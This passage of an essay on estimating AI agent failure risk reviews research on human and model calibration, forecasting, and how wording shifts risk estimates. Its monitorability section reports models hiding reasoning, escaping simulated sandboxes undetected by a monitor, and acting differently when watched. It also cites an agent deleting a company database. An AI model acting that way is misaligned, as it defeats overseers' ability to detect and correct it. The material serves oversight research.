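The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has separated judging probability from judging acceptability. *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects* (Craig, Dujardin and colleagues, 2020) describes EFSA's assessment of pesticide residues that may harm the thyroid. Risk managers chose the safety limit, and scientific experts then judged how certain they were that people's exposure stayed within it.

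The limit uses a *margin of exposure*, which is the highest dose that showed no harm in studies divided by the dose people actually eat. A larger margin is safer. For several pesticides together, the combined margin is

1 / (1/M₁ + 1/M₂ + …)

where M₁, M₂ and so on are the margins of the individual pesticides. Two pesticides with margins of 200 and 300 have a combined margin of 120. Representatives of the EU's member states agreed that the combined margin should be at least 100 for a consumer at the 99.9th percentile of exposure, someone who takes in more than 99.9% of the population does. The figure of 100 allows a factor of ten for differences between species and another ten for differences between people.

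EFSA's model covered 128 substances and ten groups of consumers. For the most exposed children and toddlers, it gave margins between 100 and 199, at or just above the limit. Experts then identified 31 sources of uncertainty, such as missing data on how much residue is lost in cooking, and judged how much each could have changed the result. Combining these judgements with simulations raised the margins to around two to four times the model's figures. It also gave a lower bound on the certainty that each group was within the limit.

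Subtracting each bound from 100% gives an upper bound on the probability that the group was over the limit. We can then compare this upper bound with α.

| Consumers | Certainty of being within the limit | Is the probability of exceeding it at least 10%? | At least 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four adult groups | Over 99% | No | No |
| Two groups of children | Over 95% | No | Undecided |
| One group of children, one of toddlers | Over 90% | No | Undecided |
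| Two groups of toddlers | Over 85% | Undecided | Undecided |

An expert can give a bound more easily than an exact probability. Someone who can't decide between 3% and 8% can still say "less than 10%" with some confidence. But some cases stay undecided, such as the two groups of toddlers, whose probability of exceeding the limit could be 14% or 1%.

The experts had to judge only how certain it was that exposure stayed within the limit, and the officials decided whether the limit was strict enough. An overseer could likewise report that the probability of a deletion is below 5% and let someone else decide whether that is low enough. At α = 10% the label would be "no", but the owner of the data could still pause the agent.

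The comparison is limited because Craig and colleagues assessed what Europeans had eaten between 2014 and 2016, and nobody can rerun those years to see how often the margin falls below 100. The experts' 85% and 99% therefore describe how sure they were about a single fact, and their calibration is hard to check. A developer who can restart an agent from the same point, however, can test an overseer's "less than 5%".

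## How well people predict the failures of AI systems

Most of the evidence so far concerns people's judgments about weather, illness, politics and machines that don't use AI. The fifth premise behind human labels is that skill at these judgments carries over to AI systems. Experiments with robots test this premise on single runs, and forecasts of AI progress test it over months and years.

### Betting on a robot

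Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, asked 326 people online to predict whether a robot arm would put a plastic bottle in a bin in a series of videos. Before each video, participants staked $2 of their $10 pay on either the robot or a fair coin, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The first video showed a success, one of five failures, or one of those failures followed by a success. Everyone then watched two more successes.

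Violette and colleagues combined each bet and confidence rating into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The table gives the average change after the first video.

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
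| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |

Participants lost the most confidence when the robot moved badly, and little or none when it smoothly put the wrong object in the bin. Of those who saw it throw away the thermos, 42% thought it had succeeded. Each video had only about 30 viewers, and after the researchers corrected for running several tests, there was only weak evidence that the five failures had different effects.

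If the pattern is real, it's a problem for overseers of AI agents. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found a token, wrote a valid command and sent it without difficulty. An overseer who judges reliability by how smoothly an agent works would have seen little to worry about.

After the two final successes, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. That was probably sensible, because the bet only requires a success rate above 50%. Someone who began by thinking every success rate equally likely, then saw one failure and two successes, should give the next attempt a 60% chance of success. But that leaves a 40% risk of failure, well above the threshold of α = 10%. The bets don't show whether participants would have recognized that the risk was above this threshold.

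The results also don't show whether the participants' expectations were accurate. The robot arm had no success rate of its own to predict, because a person controlled it remotely, without the participants knowing, and made it succeed or fail as the experiment required.

### What a success rate is worth

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, used robots that did have measured success rates. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Each participant considered 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator, and saw up to four pieces of information about each:

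- the robot's estimated success rate on the task
- the way it would most likely fail
- its past success rate on a similar task
- a past failure on a similar task

The "estimates" were measured rates, so they were as good as such estimates could be. Participants then watched a real attempt, with success or failure drawn at random according to the measured rate.

Only the success rate for the task itself made predictions significantly more accurate. With it, participants were right 61.9% of the time, while someone who always predicted success would have been right about 66% of the time, the robots' average success rate. However, Sheidlower and colleagues did not ask for predictions directly. They asked whether participants were confident in the robot's ability to do the task, and counted agreement as a prediction of success and any other answer, including a neutral one, as a prediction of failure.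 A participant who thought success slightly more likely than not could easily have chosen the neutral answer and been counted as predicting failure.

Participants were poor judges of which information improved their predictions. They most often rated the success rate on a similar task as useful (84% did), but it didn't significantly improve their predictions. Neither did descriptions of failures, which most participants also found useful. (A description could still help someone prepare for a particular failure, such as a dropped vase, but this measure wouldn't detect that benefit.) Overseers who ask for more information about an agent may therefore feel better informed without predicting its failures more accurately.

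When participants were most confident in the robot, its stated success rate averaged only about 76%. Treating such a task as safe at α = 10% would have been wrong, because the robot fails about one time in four. But the confidence scale had no percentages, so participants may not have believed these tasks met that threshold.

Systems with the same success rate can also differ in where they fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of six self-driving cars that all average 62.5% performance. One car's performance depends mainly on how winding the road is, and another's on fog, while the failures of a third follow no simple pattern. A passenger who can see the route can predict the first car's performance fairly well, but skill would help little in predicting the third's. Overseers' accuracy therefore depends partly on the system. The paper argues that, other things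 being equal, people should prefer the system whose failures are easier to predict.

### What people infer from an AI's answers

People rarely see an AI system attempt the exact task they have in mind, so they generalise from what they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of such generalisations across 79 tasks. People saw a language model get one question right or wrong, then judged whether it would succeed at another. Their judgements followed patterns consistent enough for a program to learn to predict, but the models' abilities often didn't follow those patterns.

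As a result, a more capable model could do worse on the questions people chose to give it, especially when the penalty for mistakes was high. Suppose a right answer earns $1 and a wrong one costs $10. People see a weak model fail at simple questions, so they trust it with only ten. It gets them all right and earns $10. They see a strong model answer hard questions, so they trust it with 80. It gets 72 right and eight wrong, and loses $8.

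The difficulty of a question is the most obvious basis for predicting whether an AI system will get it wrong. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues found that questions people find easy are easier for language models too. But in every range of easy questions, the larger, more heavily trained models made some mistakes, and people could not reliably catch them. Schellaert, one of Zhou's co-authors, concludes in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that people rely on models too much and "cannot recognise incorrect results at different difficulty levels".

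An overseer who judges by task difficulty could therefore rank runs sensibly and still label them wrongly. If an agent fails on 3% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, the overseer is right that the easy ones are safer, but both rates exceed α = 1%, so the correct label is yes for both.

Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, which answered single questions and took no actions. Models have improved so much since then that the error rates no longer apply. The way people generalise has probably changed less, but neither study shows how well it works for judging an agent that takes 100 actions in a row.

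### Asking the agent

An overseer who can't predict an agent's failures might ask the agent to predict them. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three AI models 100 programming tasks. For each attempt, they asked a separate copy of the same model to inspect the code without running tests and estimate the probability that the attempt had succeeded.

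| Model | Average estimate after the work was finished | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Before the work began, Gemini's estimates averaged 99%. Read as a risk of failure, that is 1%, when the real figure was 78%.

The estimates also barely distinguished good work from bad. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 after seeing the finished code. They did slightly better before the work began, at 0.53 to 0.64, although they had less information. The difference could be due to chance, but one example suggests a reason for it. A model gave a task a 45% chance of success because a crucial detail would be hard to find. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible-looking solution, but the solution failed.

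Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this lowered the estimates about equally for work that passed and work that failed, so a formula could have made the same correction. For the other two models, estimates fell more for work that failed. If that difference holds in a larger sample, it would mean that looking for bugs also helps these models tell failed work from work that passed.

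Polling several models wouldn't have fixed the problem. For 87% of tasks, all three models agreed before the work began on whether success was more likely than failure, but their shared prediction was right for only 13% of those tasks.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested a prediction closer to the one overseers would have to make. They gave ten models 500 programming tasks with a budget of 70 tool calls per task, and after every call asked the model for the probability that it would succeed before the budget ran out. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as a task progressed. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end of a task than after the first call.

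Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell instead. Estimates of success dropped as the work progressed in 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's runs, and three quarters of the way through they averaged 17%, below the true success rate of 27%. The two experiments used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work for estimates, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy, which may be less confident in work it didn't do. The drop in confidence did little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, because it was about the same size in both.

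Some models made better decisions after experiencing failure. In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, a model could accept or decline each of nine programming jobs in turn, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The jobs were chosen so that the model could do half of them. The models' decisions made sense given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 turned down more jobs and earned more, but every model's average estimate stayed above 50%.

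These two studies don't show that people would do better, because neither asked people to judge the same runs. In earlier research that Barkan and colleagues cite, models predicted their own performance on trivia and similar questions at least as accurately as people usually predicted theirs. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly.

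### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of AI progress show how well people predict what AI systems will be able to do. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the first 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

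| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, superforecasters more than experts. Rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four errors, so they aren't independent. The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually removed.

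Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. This is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Overseers' estimates also need to be compared with simple rules. If an agent reached danger in 2% of last month's runs, an overseer adds information only if their estimates are more accurate than answering "2%" every time.

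The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a monthly panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about the longest software tasks that the best AI model could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5.

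On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. For the experts' median to be right, the record could grow by only 18 minutes in almost eight months. Between mid-2025 and this survey, experts and superforecasters had also raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* describes how three researchers at the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, postponed their predicted dates for human-level AI during 2025. In 2026, two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved theirs earlier again. The question is still unsettled, so these revisions don't show which forecast was wrong.

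Overseers who underestimate what AI systems can do may misjudge the risks in either direction. A more capable agent may be less likely to delete a database by accident and more likely to find a way around a permission check that would otherwise stop it. An overseer whose knowledge of AI is a year out of date could therefore overestimate the first risk and underestimate the second.

### The case against numbers for catastrophe

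Estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction can't be checked within a few years, as a forecast of a mathematics score can. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these estimates. They say a probability can be justified to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

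One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, as a car insurer does. Extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases. Suggested substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, provide little evidence about whether anyone could lose control of a superintelligent system.

People can also estimate a probability by calculating it from a tested theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.

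The last reason to trust a forecast is that the forecaster has a good record. But a good record on elections is weak evidence that someone can predict extinction, and even a long record is very little evidence of how well they estimate tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the first to reliably get the better Brier score.

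Without any of these supports, they argue, the estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers", and they vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median superforecaster said 0.38%. Months of argument did not bring the estimates closer together. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Members of the public also gave far lower estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages.

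One reply is that even events that look unique belong to some wider class. Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, points out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented but could still count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such comparisons can work in geopolitics, but think extinction is much further from anything that has happened. They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that it is legitimate in principle to give a unique event a probability, but they object that the probabilities given for extinction have too little justification.

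A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would increase it. They answer this kind of objection by saying that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom. This is a political principle, and someone who thinks the possible harm is large enough could reasonably put the burden on people who oppose restrictions.

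The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to make the disagreement testable. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 22 people looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Some of them put that risk at 20% and others at 0.12%. The answers could eventually provide some evidence about the long-range forecasts. So far, the tournament's results support the sceptics on this point, because accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk.

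### The same objection over 100 steps

Much of this applies less strongly when the question is whether one agent will delete live data within its next 100 tool calls. Earlier sessions of the same agent provide a base rate. The outcome is known within minutes or hours, so an overseer can build a track record of predicting that kind of event. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and that forecasters can demonstrate skill at predicting AI milestones.

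Their trillion forecasts shrink as well. Most of that number comes from luck, because the two forecasters judged different events. If both judge the same events, their scores differ only where the true probability, p, is below 1%. There, the cautious forecaster's Brier score is worse by an average of

(0.01 − p)²

which is at most 0.0001. That is tiny, but with much of the luck removed, about 100,000 events are enough to detect it. If the developer picks only situations with a risk below 1%, spread evenly over that range, about 1,000 are enough. And if a developer can restart one agent from the same point, 299 clean runs exclude a risk of 1% without any scoring at all.

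Another reader of the essay pointed out that the probability of a catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it. The reader added that nobody can say what "doing nothing" would mean for AI, because companies make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development. Someone asking about a single session can remove this ambiguity by specifying which safeguards stay in place and that nobody steps in.

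Other parts of the objection still hold. No tested theory predicts how an agent will behave in a situation unlike those in its record. If the danger is something the agent has never done, such as copying itself to an outside server, the base rate is zero however many runs there have been, and we can't tell from that whether the true probability is one in 10,000 or one in a million. A base rate also stops being useful once the agent it was measured on is replaced.

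### When the record belongs to an older model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the institute's hardest network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. All three models had their cyber safeguards switched off, so the public versions might not succeed. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the AISI experts who built the test had expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

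An overseer who judged GPT-6 Astra by its predecessor's record would have put the probability of a break-in near zero, when it was actually close to 100%. Most updates cause much smaller changes, but the possibility of one this large can be enough to change a label.

Suppose an agent has a risk of 0.1% per run, established over thousands of runs, and its developer then replaces the underlying model. The overseer thinks there is a 95% chance that the risk is still 0.1% and a 5% chance that it is now 30%. The estimate should be

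0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 30% ≈ 1.6%

so at α = 1% the correct answer changes from no to yes, although nothing has gone wrong. The old record can't bring the estimate back down, but a few new runs can. If the risk had risen to 30%, 20 clean runs in a row would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of happening. After seeing them, the overseer can return to about 0.1%. Smaller changes take longer to rule out: if the worry is that the risk has risen to 2%, it takes about 150 clean runs before a clean record would be surprising.

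### When the log says less

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and this text can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. AI monitors typically review this text along with the agent's actions (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A human overseer reading the log depends on the same evidence, which is becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected in May.

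凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, states that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

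A log with nothing suspicious in it is therefore less reassuring than it used to be. Suppose 5% of runs end in danger, the agent mentions its plan in 80% of those runs, and 1% of harmless runs contain something resembling such a plan. If the overseer finds no sign of a plan, the risk falls from 5% to about 1%. If a newer model mentions its plan in only 30% of dangerous runs, the same log leaves a risk of 3.6%, which changes the correct answer at α = 2% from no to yes.

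Overseers who see only a system's actions can also be misled. The institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of all its test runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

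The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored. This weakens the remedy for an out-of-date record, because 20 clean runs in a test are good evidence about live use only if the agent behaves the same way in both.

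## Question wordings that change the answers

Overseers can give very different answers to two wordings of the same question, and the answers that sound more careful may not be more accurate. Suppose overseers estimate a session's risk at 2% on average under one wording and 6% under another. The first wording was better if repeated runs show a true risk of 1%, but the second was better if they show 8%. Without those runs, the comparison shows only that wording affects the estimates.

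Most studies of wording measure only how people's estimates, worries or choices change, often with no correct answer to compare them with. A few experiments also measured accuracy by using problems that have a correct answer.

### Percentages, odds and frequencies

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risks, also surveyed members of the public. When people gave percentages, their median estimate of extinction risk was 5%. When they gave odds, such as "1 in 1,000", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For any α between those two figures, the wording alone would change the typical person's answer to whether the risk exceeds α.

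The odds format may not explain all of the difference in answers, because the two versions also showed people different example probabilities. Someone who has just read about extremely rare events may pick a smaller number in any format. One reader of the institute's announcement suggested that the format matters by itself, since people usually see percentages in subjects like elections and odds in subjects like lotteries. Another proposed a test to separate the two explanations. Some people would answer in percentages after seeing rare examples, such as a 0.0003% lifetime risk of dying from lightning, and others would answer in odds after seeing common ones, such as a 1 in 2 chance of a coin landing tails.

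Readers also asked whether the percentage format could have produced the experts' estimates of AI risk. A member of the institute's staff guessed that the format affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change an estimate a thousandfold. The survey could not test the estimates' accuracy, because nobody knows the true risk of extinction.

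Number formats also affect professionals who judge risk. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) gave case summaries of psychiatric patients to forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. Clinicians who answered with frequencies, such as 10 out of 100, gave lower estimates on average than those who answered with probabilities. Yet clinicians who estimated a patient's risk at 10 out of 100 considered the patient more dangerous than those who estimated it at 10%.

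Frequencies also caused more alarm when the researchers supplied the number. Some clinicians read that 20 out of every 100 patients similar to Mr Jones would commit an act of violence, and 41% of them refused to discharge him. Others read that such patients had a 20% chance of committing one, and only 21% refused. The researchers think that frequencies, unlike percentages, make people picture violent patients. They measured estimates, perceived danger and decisions, but not accuracy.

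In the same research, clinicians gave lower estimates when the answer scale had more options for small probabilities. Using frequencies or teaching clinicians to judge probabilities did not remove this effect.

This is a problem for anyone who sets α at 1% or less. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasters need answer options that distinguish finely between very small probabilities. But adding options such as 0.01% and 0.1% will probably lower everyone's answers, including those of overseers who would otherwise have correctly said 2%. An empty box that accepts decimals avoids suggesting a range, but overseers who seldom use such small numbers may fill it in poorly. The paper also recommends practice with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. Since the outcomes there are known, this practice could show which scale gives more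 accurate answers.

The case for numbers over words is stronger. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested 1,202 people and found that they came closer to the intended meaning of a probability when they saw a number, alone or next to a phrase, than when they saw only the phrase. A number can therefore help the developer understand what an overseer meant, whether or not the overseer's judgement is right.

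### Asking about the runs that are still safe

McCloy and colleagues did measure accuracy. They gave people problems about cumulative risk, told them the risk at each step, and compared their answers with the calculated ones. In one problem, an infection strikes a village once a year and each person has a 30% chance of catching it. Of 1,000 people, 700 escape in the first year. The next question came in two versions:

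- *Everyone:* these 1,000 people live in the village for a second year. How many of them will have escaped over the two years?
- *Those not yet harmed:* the people who escaped in the first year live there for a second year. How many of them will also escape in the second?

The answer is 490 either way, but the second version directs attention to the 700 people still uninfected after the first year. Repeating the step for the third year leaves 343 uninfected, so 657 people catch the infection at least once.

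In the first experiment, 37 people, most of them undergraduates in Dublin, each made 24 estimates across three such problems. Half of the groups saw the risk as a percentage and half as a frequency. The table gives the average number of correct estimates.

| Question asked about | Percentages | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16.7 | 14.2 |
| Those not yet harmed | 21.7 | 22.3 |

Asking about people not yet harmed doubled the average score on the final question, how many people would be harmed at least once, from 1.06 to 2.12 out of 3. Turning percentages into counts made no reliable difference, though an experiment with nine or ten people per group could easily miss a small one. This result is evidence against the common advice that using counts is enough to make a problem easy.

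The participants' rough work shows why the wording helped. Some people subtracted the same number every year, which leaves 100 healthy villagers after three years instead of 343. Others assumed 700 would still be healthy at the end. When the question drew attention to the people not yet harmed, 17 of 19 participants used the correct method on at least two of the three problems, compared with 7 of 18 when it did not.

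The second experiment asked directly about harm, as a question to overseers would. It used only percentages. Each of 58 students worked through one problem about a fruit that makes 20% of people ill per portion. Of 1,000 people who eat three portions, 488 fall ill at least once. About 58% of the students got this right when the questions pointed to the people who were still well, compared with about a quarter of the others. (Those shares assume that two column headings in the published table are the wrong way round, because as printed they contradict the text.)

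Even the groups with the harder wording did much better than people in earlier studies, where hardly anyone found the right answer. McCloy and colleagues attribute this to the smaller steps and the whole numbers. They had no group that answered only the final question, so their experiments can't show how much each helped.

Better wording can help overseers add up the risk across steps, but it can't help them estimate the hazard at each step. No one can answer 100 separate questions about 100 tool calls, so a developer could instead ask how likely a failure is in the first 50 calls, then how likely one is in the next 50 for runs that haven't failed yet.

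Pictures can also show people the steps, but people may learn the wrong number from a convincing picture. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, recruited 1,592 Americans the day before Thanksgiving in 2020. Some saw a series of pictures explaining how a 4% infection rate becomes a 40% risk at a dinner for ten. Others saw a bar chart of the result, a personal story about catching Covid, or both. The study mainly measured people's worries and holiday plans. In a follow-up study, the step-by-step pictures increased trust in the data by making people feel they understood it.

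However, the 40% figure comes from adding 4% ten times. If the guests' infections are independent, the chance that at least one of them is infected is 34%. Measuring people's trust in a figure is therefore a poor way to test whether they can work out the right one.

### One trip or a lifetime

In the 1970s, most American drivers knew that seat belts worked, but few wore them. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), suggested that this was partly because drivers considered the risk of one trip at a time. They estimated that one trip in 100,000 ended in a disabling injury. People can't worry about everything, so they ignore risks that seem close to zero, and every safe trip without a belt rewards them for not wearing one.

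The average American made about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years. Over that many trips, the chance of at least one disabling injury was about 33%. The same risk might concern drivers if they thought about a lifetime of trips instead of a single one.

In one experiment, players in a game could buy farm insurance against hazards that all had the same average loss. Only 33% insured against a large loss with a probability of 0.2%, while 73% insured against a smaller one with a probability of 25%. This supports the idea that people pay more attention to likelier losses.

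Slovic and colleagues then gave 79 people the risks of driving either for one trip or for 40,000 trips. Only 4 of the 41 people in the single-trip group (10%) expected the information to change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. But the single-trip group had also read an argument that wearing seat belts was "just not necessary", and the lifetime group had read an argument that it was important. These arguments may explain as much of the difference as the number of trips does. The results also concern attitudes and intentions, not how accurately people judged the risks.

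*Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials* (Schwalm and Slovic, 1982) reports a larger test that also measured what people did. Schwalm and Slovic randomly assigned 285 people to eight groups. Five groups saw or heard messages that one person in three would be seriously injured over a lifetime of driving. The other three got a seat-belt film without risk figures, a film about drunk driving, or no message.

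Among people who received the lifetime message on both television and radio, 31% later reported wearing seat belts more often, compared with 6% of those who got no message. For people who got it in only one form, the share ranged from 11% to 24%. Among those who saw the drunk-driving film, which didn't mention seat belts, it was 14%. Observed seat-belt use rose sharply during the study, but Schwalm and Slovic could not attribute the rise to any of the messages. They suspected that the experiment itself, including the way they observed people, had affected the result.

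Six experiments published in 2020 tested whether people choose differently when a risk is stated over a longer period. Nearly 10,000 people took part, and about one in 100, chosen at random, received a payment that depended on their choices. In the first experiment, participants had $95 and could either pay 45 cents or take a 1% chance of losing $45. Some learned that the chance of a loss was 1% per round, and others that the chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds was 26%. The second group was 12 percentage points more likely to pay the 45 cents in the first round.

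When the same choice was about flood insurance, stating the risk over the longer period raised purchases by 15 and 13 percentage points in two experiments. The increase was only 6 points among people from flood-prone counties, 72% of whom bought insurance even when they saw the yearly figure. These effects mostly lasted through 15 rounds, although participants learned after each round whether a flood had occurred. In the flood-prone group, the effect disappeared in the round just after a flood.

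None of this shows that the longer period made anyone more accurate. In most versions the insurance cost exactly as much as the average loss, so buying or refusing it could be reasonable, depending on how willing a person was to take risks.

The last two experiments suggest that people responded more to the size of the stated number than to the underlying risk. In one, people saw the same flood risk stated over 5, 10, 30 or 200 years, which gave probabilities from 5% to 87%. All four versions raised purchases by 14 to 17 points compared with the yearly figure, with no reliable difference between them. The other experiment changed the period but kept the stated probability the same. A 26% chance of a flood implies a yearly risk of about 3% if it covers ten years, and about 0.15% if it covers 200. People bought insurance about equally often in both cases, although one yearly risk was 20 times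 the other. The longer period clearly reduced purchases only when the stated probability was 63%.

Some people also seemed to think the risk ended when the stated period did. Purchases dipped right after the fifth round among people who saw the five-year figure, and right after the tenth among those who saw the ten-year figure. An overseer who has watched 100 calls without a failure could similarly conclude that a "risk over 100 calls" has passed, even though the next 100 may be just as dangerous.

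If an agent that hasn't yet failed always has a 0.1% risk of failing on its next tool call, its risk of failing within 100 calls is 9.5%. The two figures describe the same risk, but overseers who treat "yes" as a request to pause the agent will probably answer yes more often after reading the 9.5% figure. That would change the labels without improving them. Asking about all 100 calls is still better if the label covers 100 calls, because most people are bad at converting a single-call risk into a risk over many calls.

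### Naming the ways an agent could fail

A developer who lists possible failures to help overseers may raise or lower their estimates of the probability of failure, depending partly on whether the list includes probabilities.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed *support theory*, in which people judge the description of an event and not the event itself. They weigh the evidence that comes to mind for one description, A, against the evidence for its alternative, B. The judged probability of A is

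s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s, or support, is the strength of that evidence. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities, which psychologists call *unpacking*, can increase its support. The list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, and makes the others easier to imagine.

Suppose an overseer hears that an agent might "cause a data loss", finds nine times as much support for a safe run as for a dangerous one, and so judges the risk to be 10%. The developer then mentions that the agent could delete a table, overwrite a backup or wipe a storage volume. If this doubles the support for danger, the judged risk rises to 2/11, or about 18%, although the event and the agent are the same. With a threshold of α = 15%, the overseer's label changes from no to yes.

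The theory predicts the direction of the change but not which answer is closer to the truth. A list helps if overseers would otherwise forget something important, as the students and mechanics did when part of the car diagram was missing. If they had already considered everything, the list makes their estimates less accurate because it only makes danger more vivid. The same mechanism applies to safe outcomes, so a question that lists five ways to fail and no way to finish safely will tend to get higher estimates of failure than one that lists both.

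Giving each item on the list a small probability can instead make the total seem less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor demonstrated this *Unlikelihood Effect* in 13 experiments. In one, all participants read that people had a 58% chance of getting an infection from a flea bite. Some read that a single kind of flea caused all of these infections, and others read that seven kinds each caused infections in 7% to 10% of people. The second group judged the infection less likely, even though the total was the same. Karmarkar and Kupor proposed that the small numbers made people think of the infection as unlikely.

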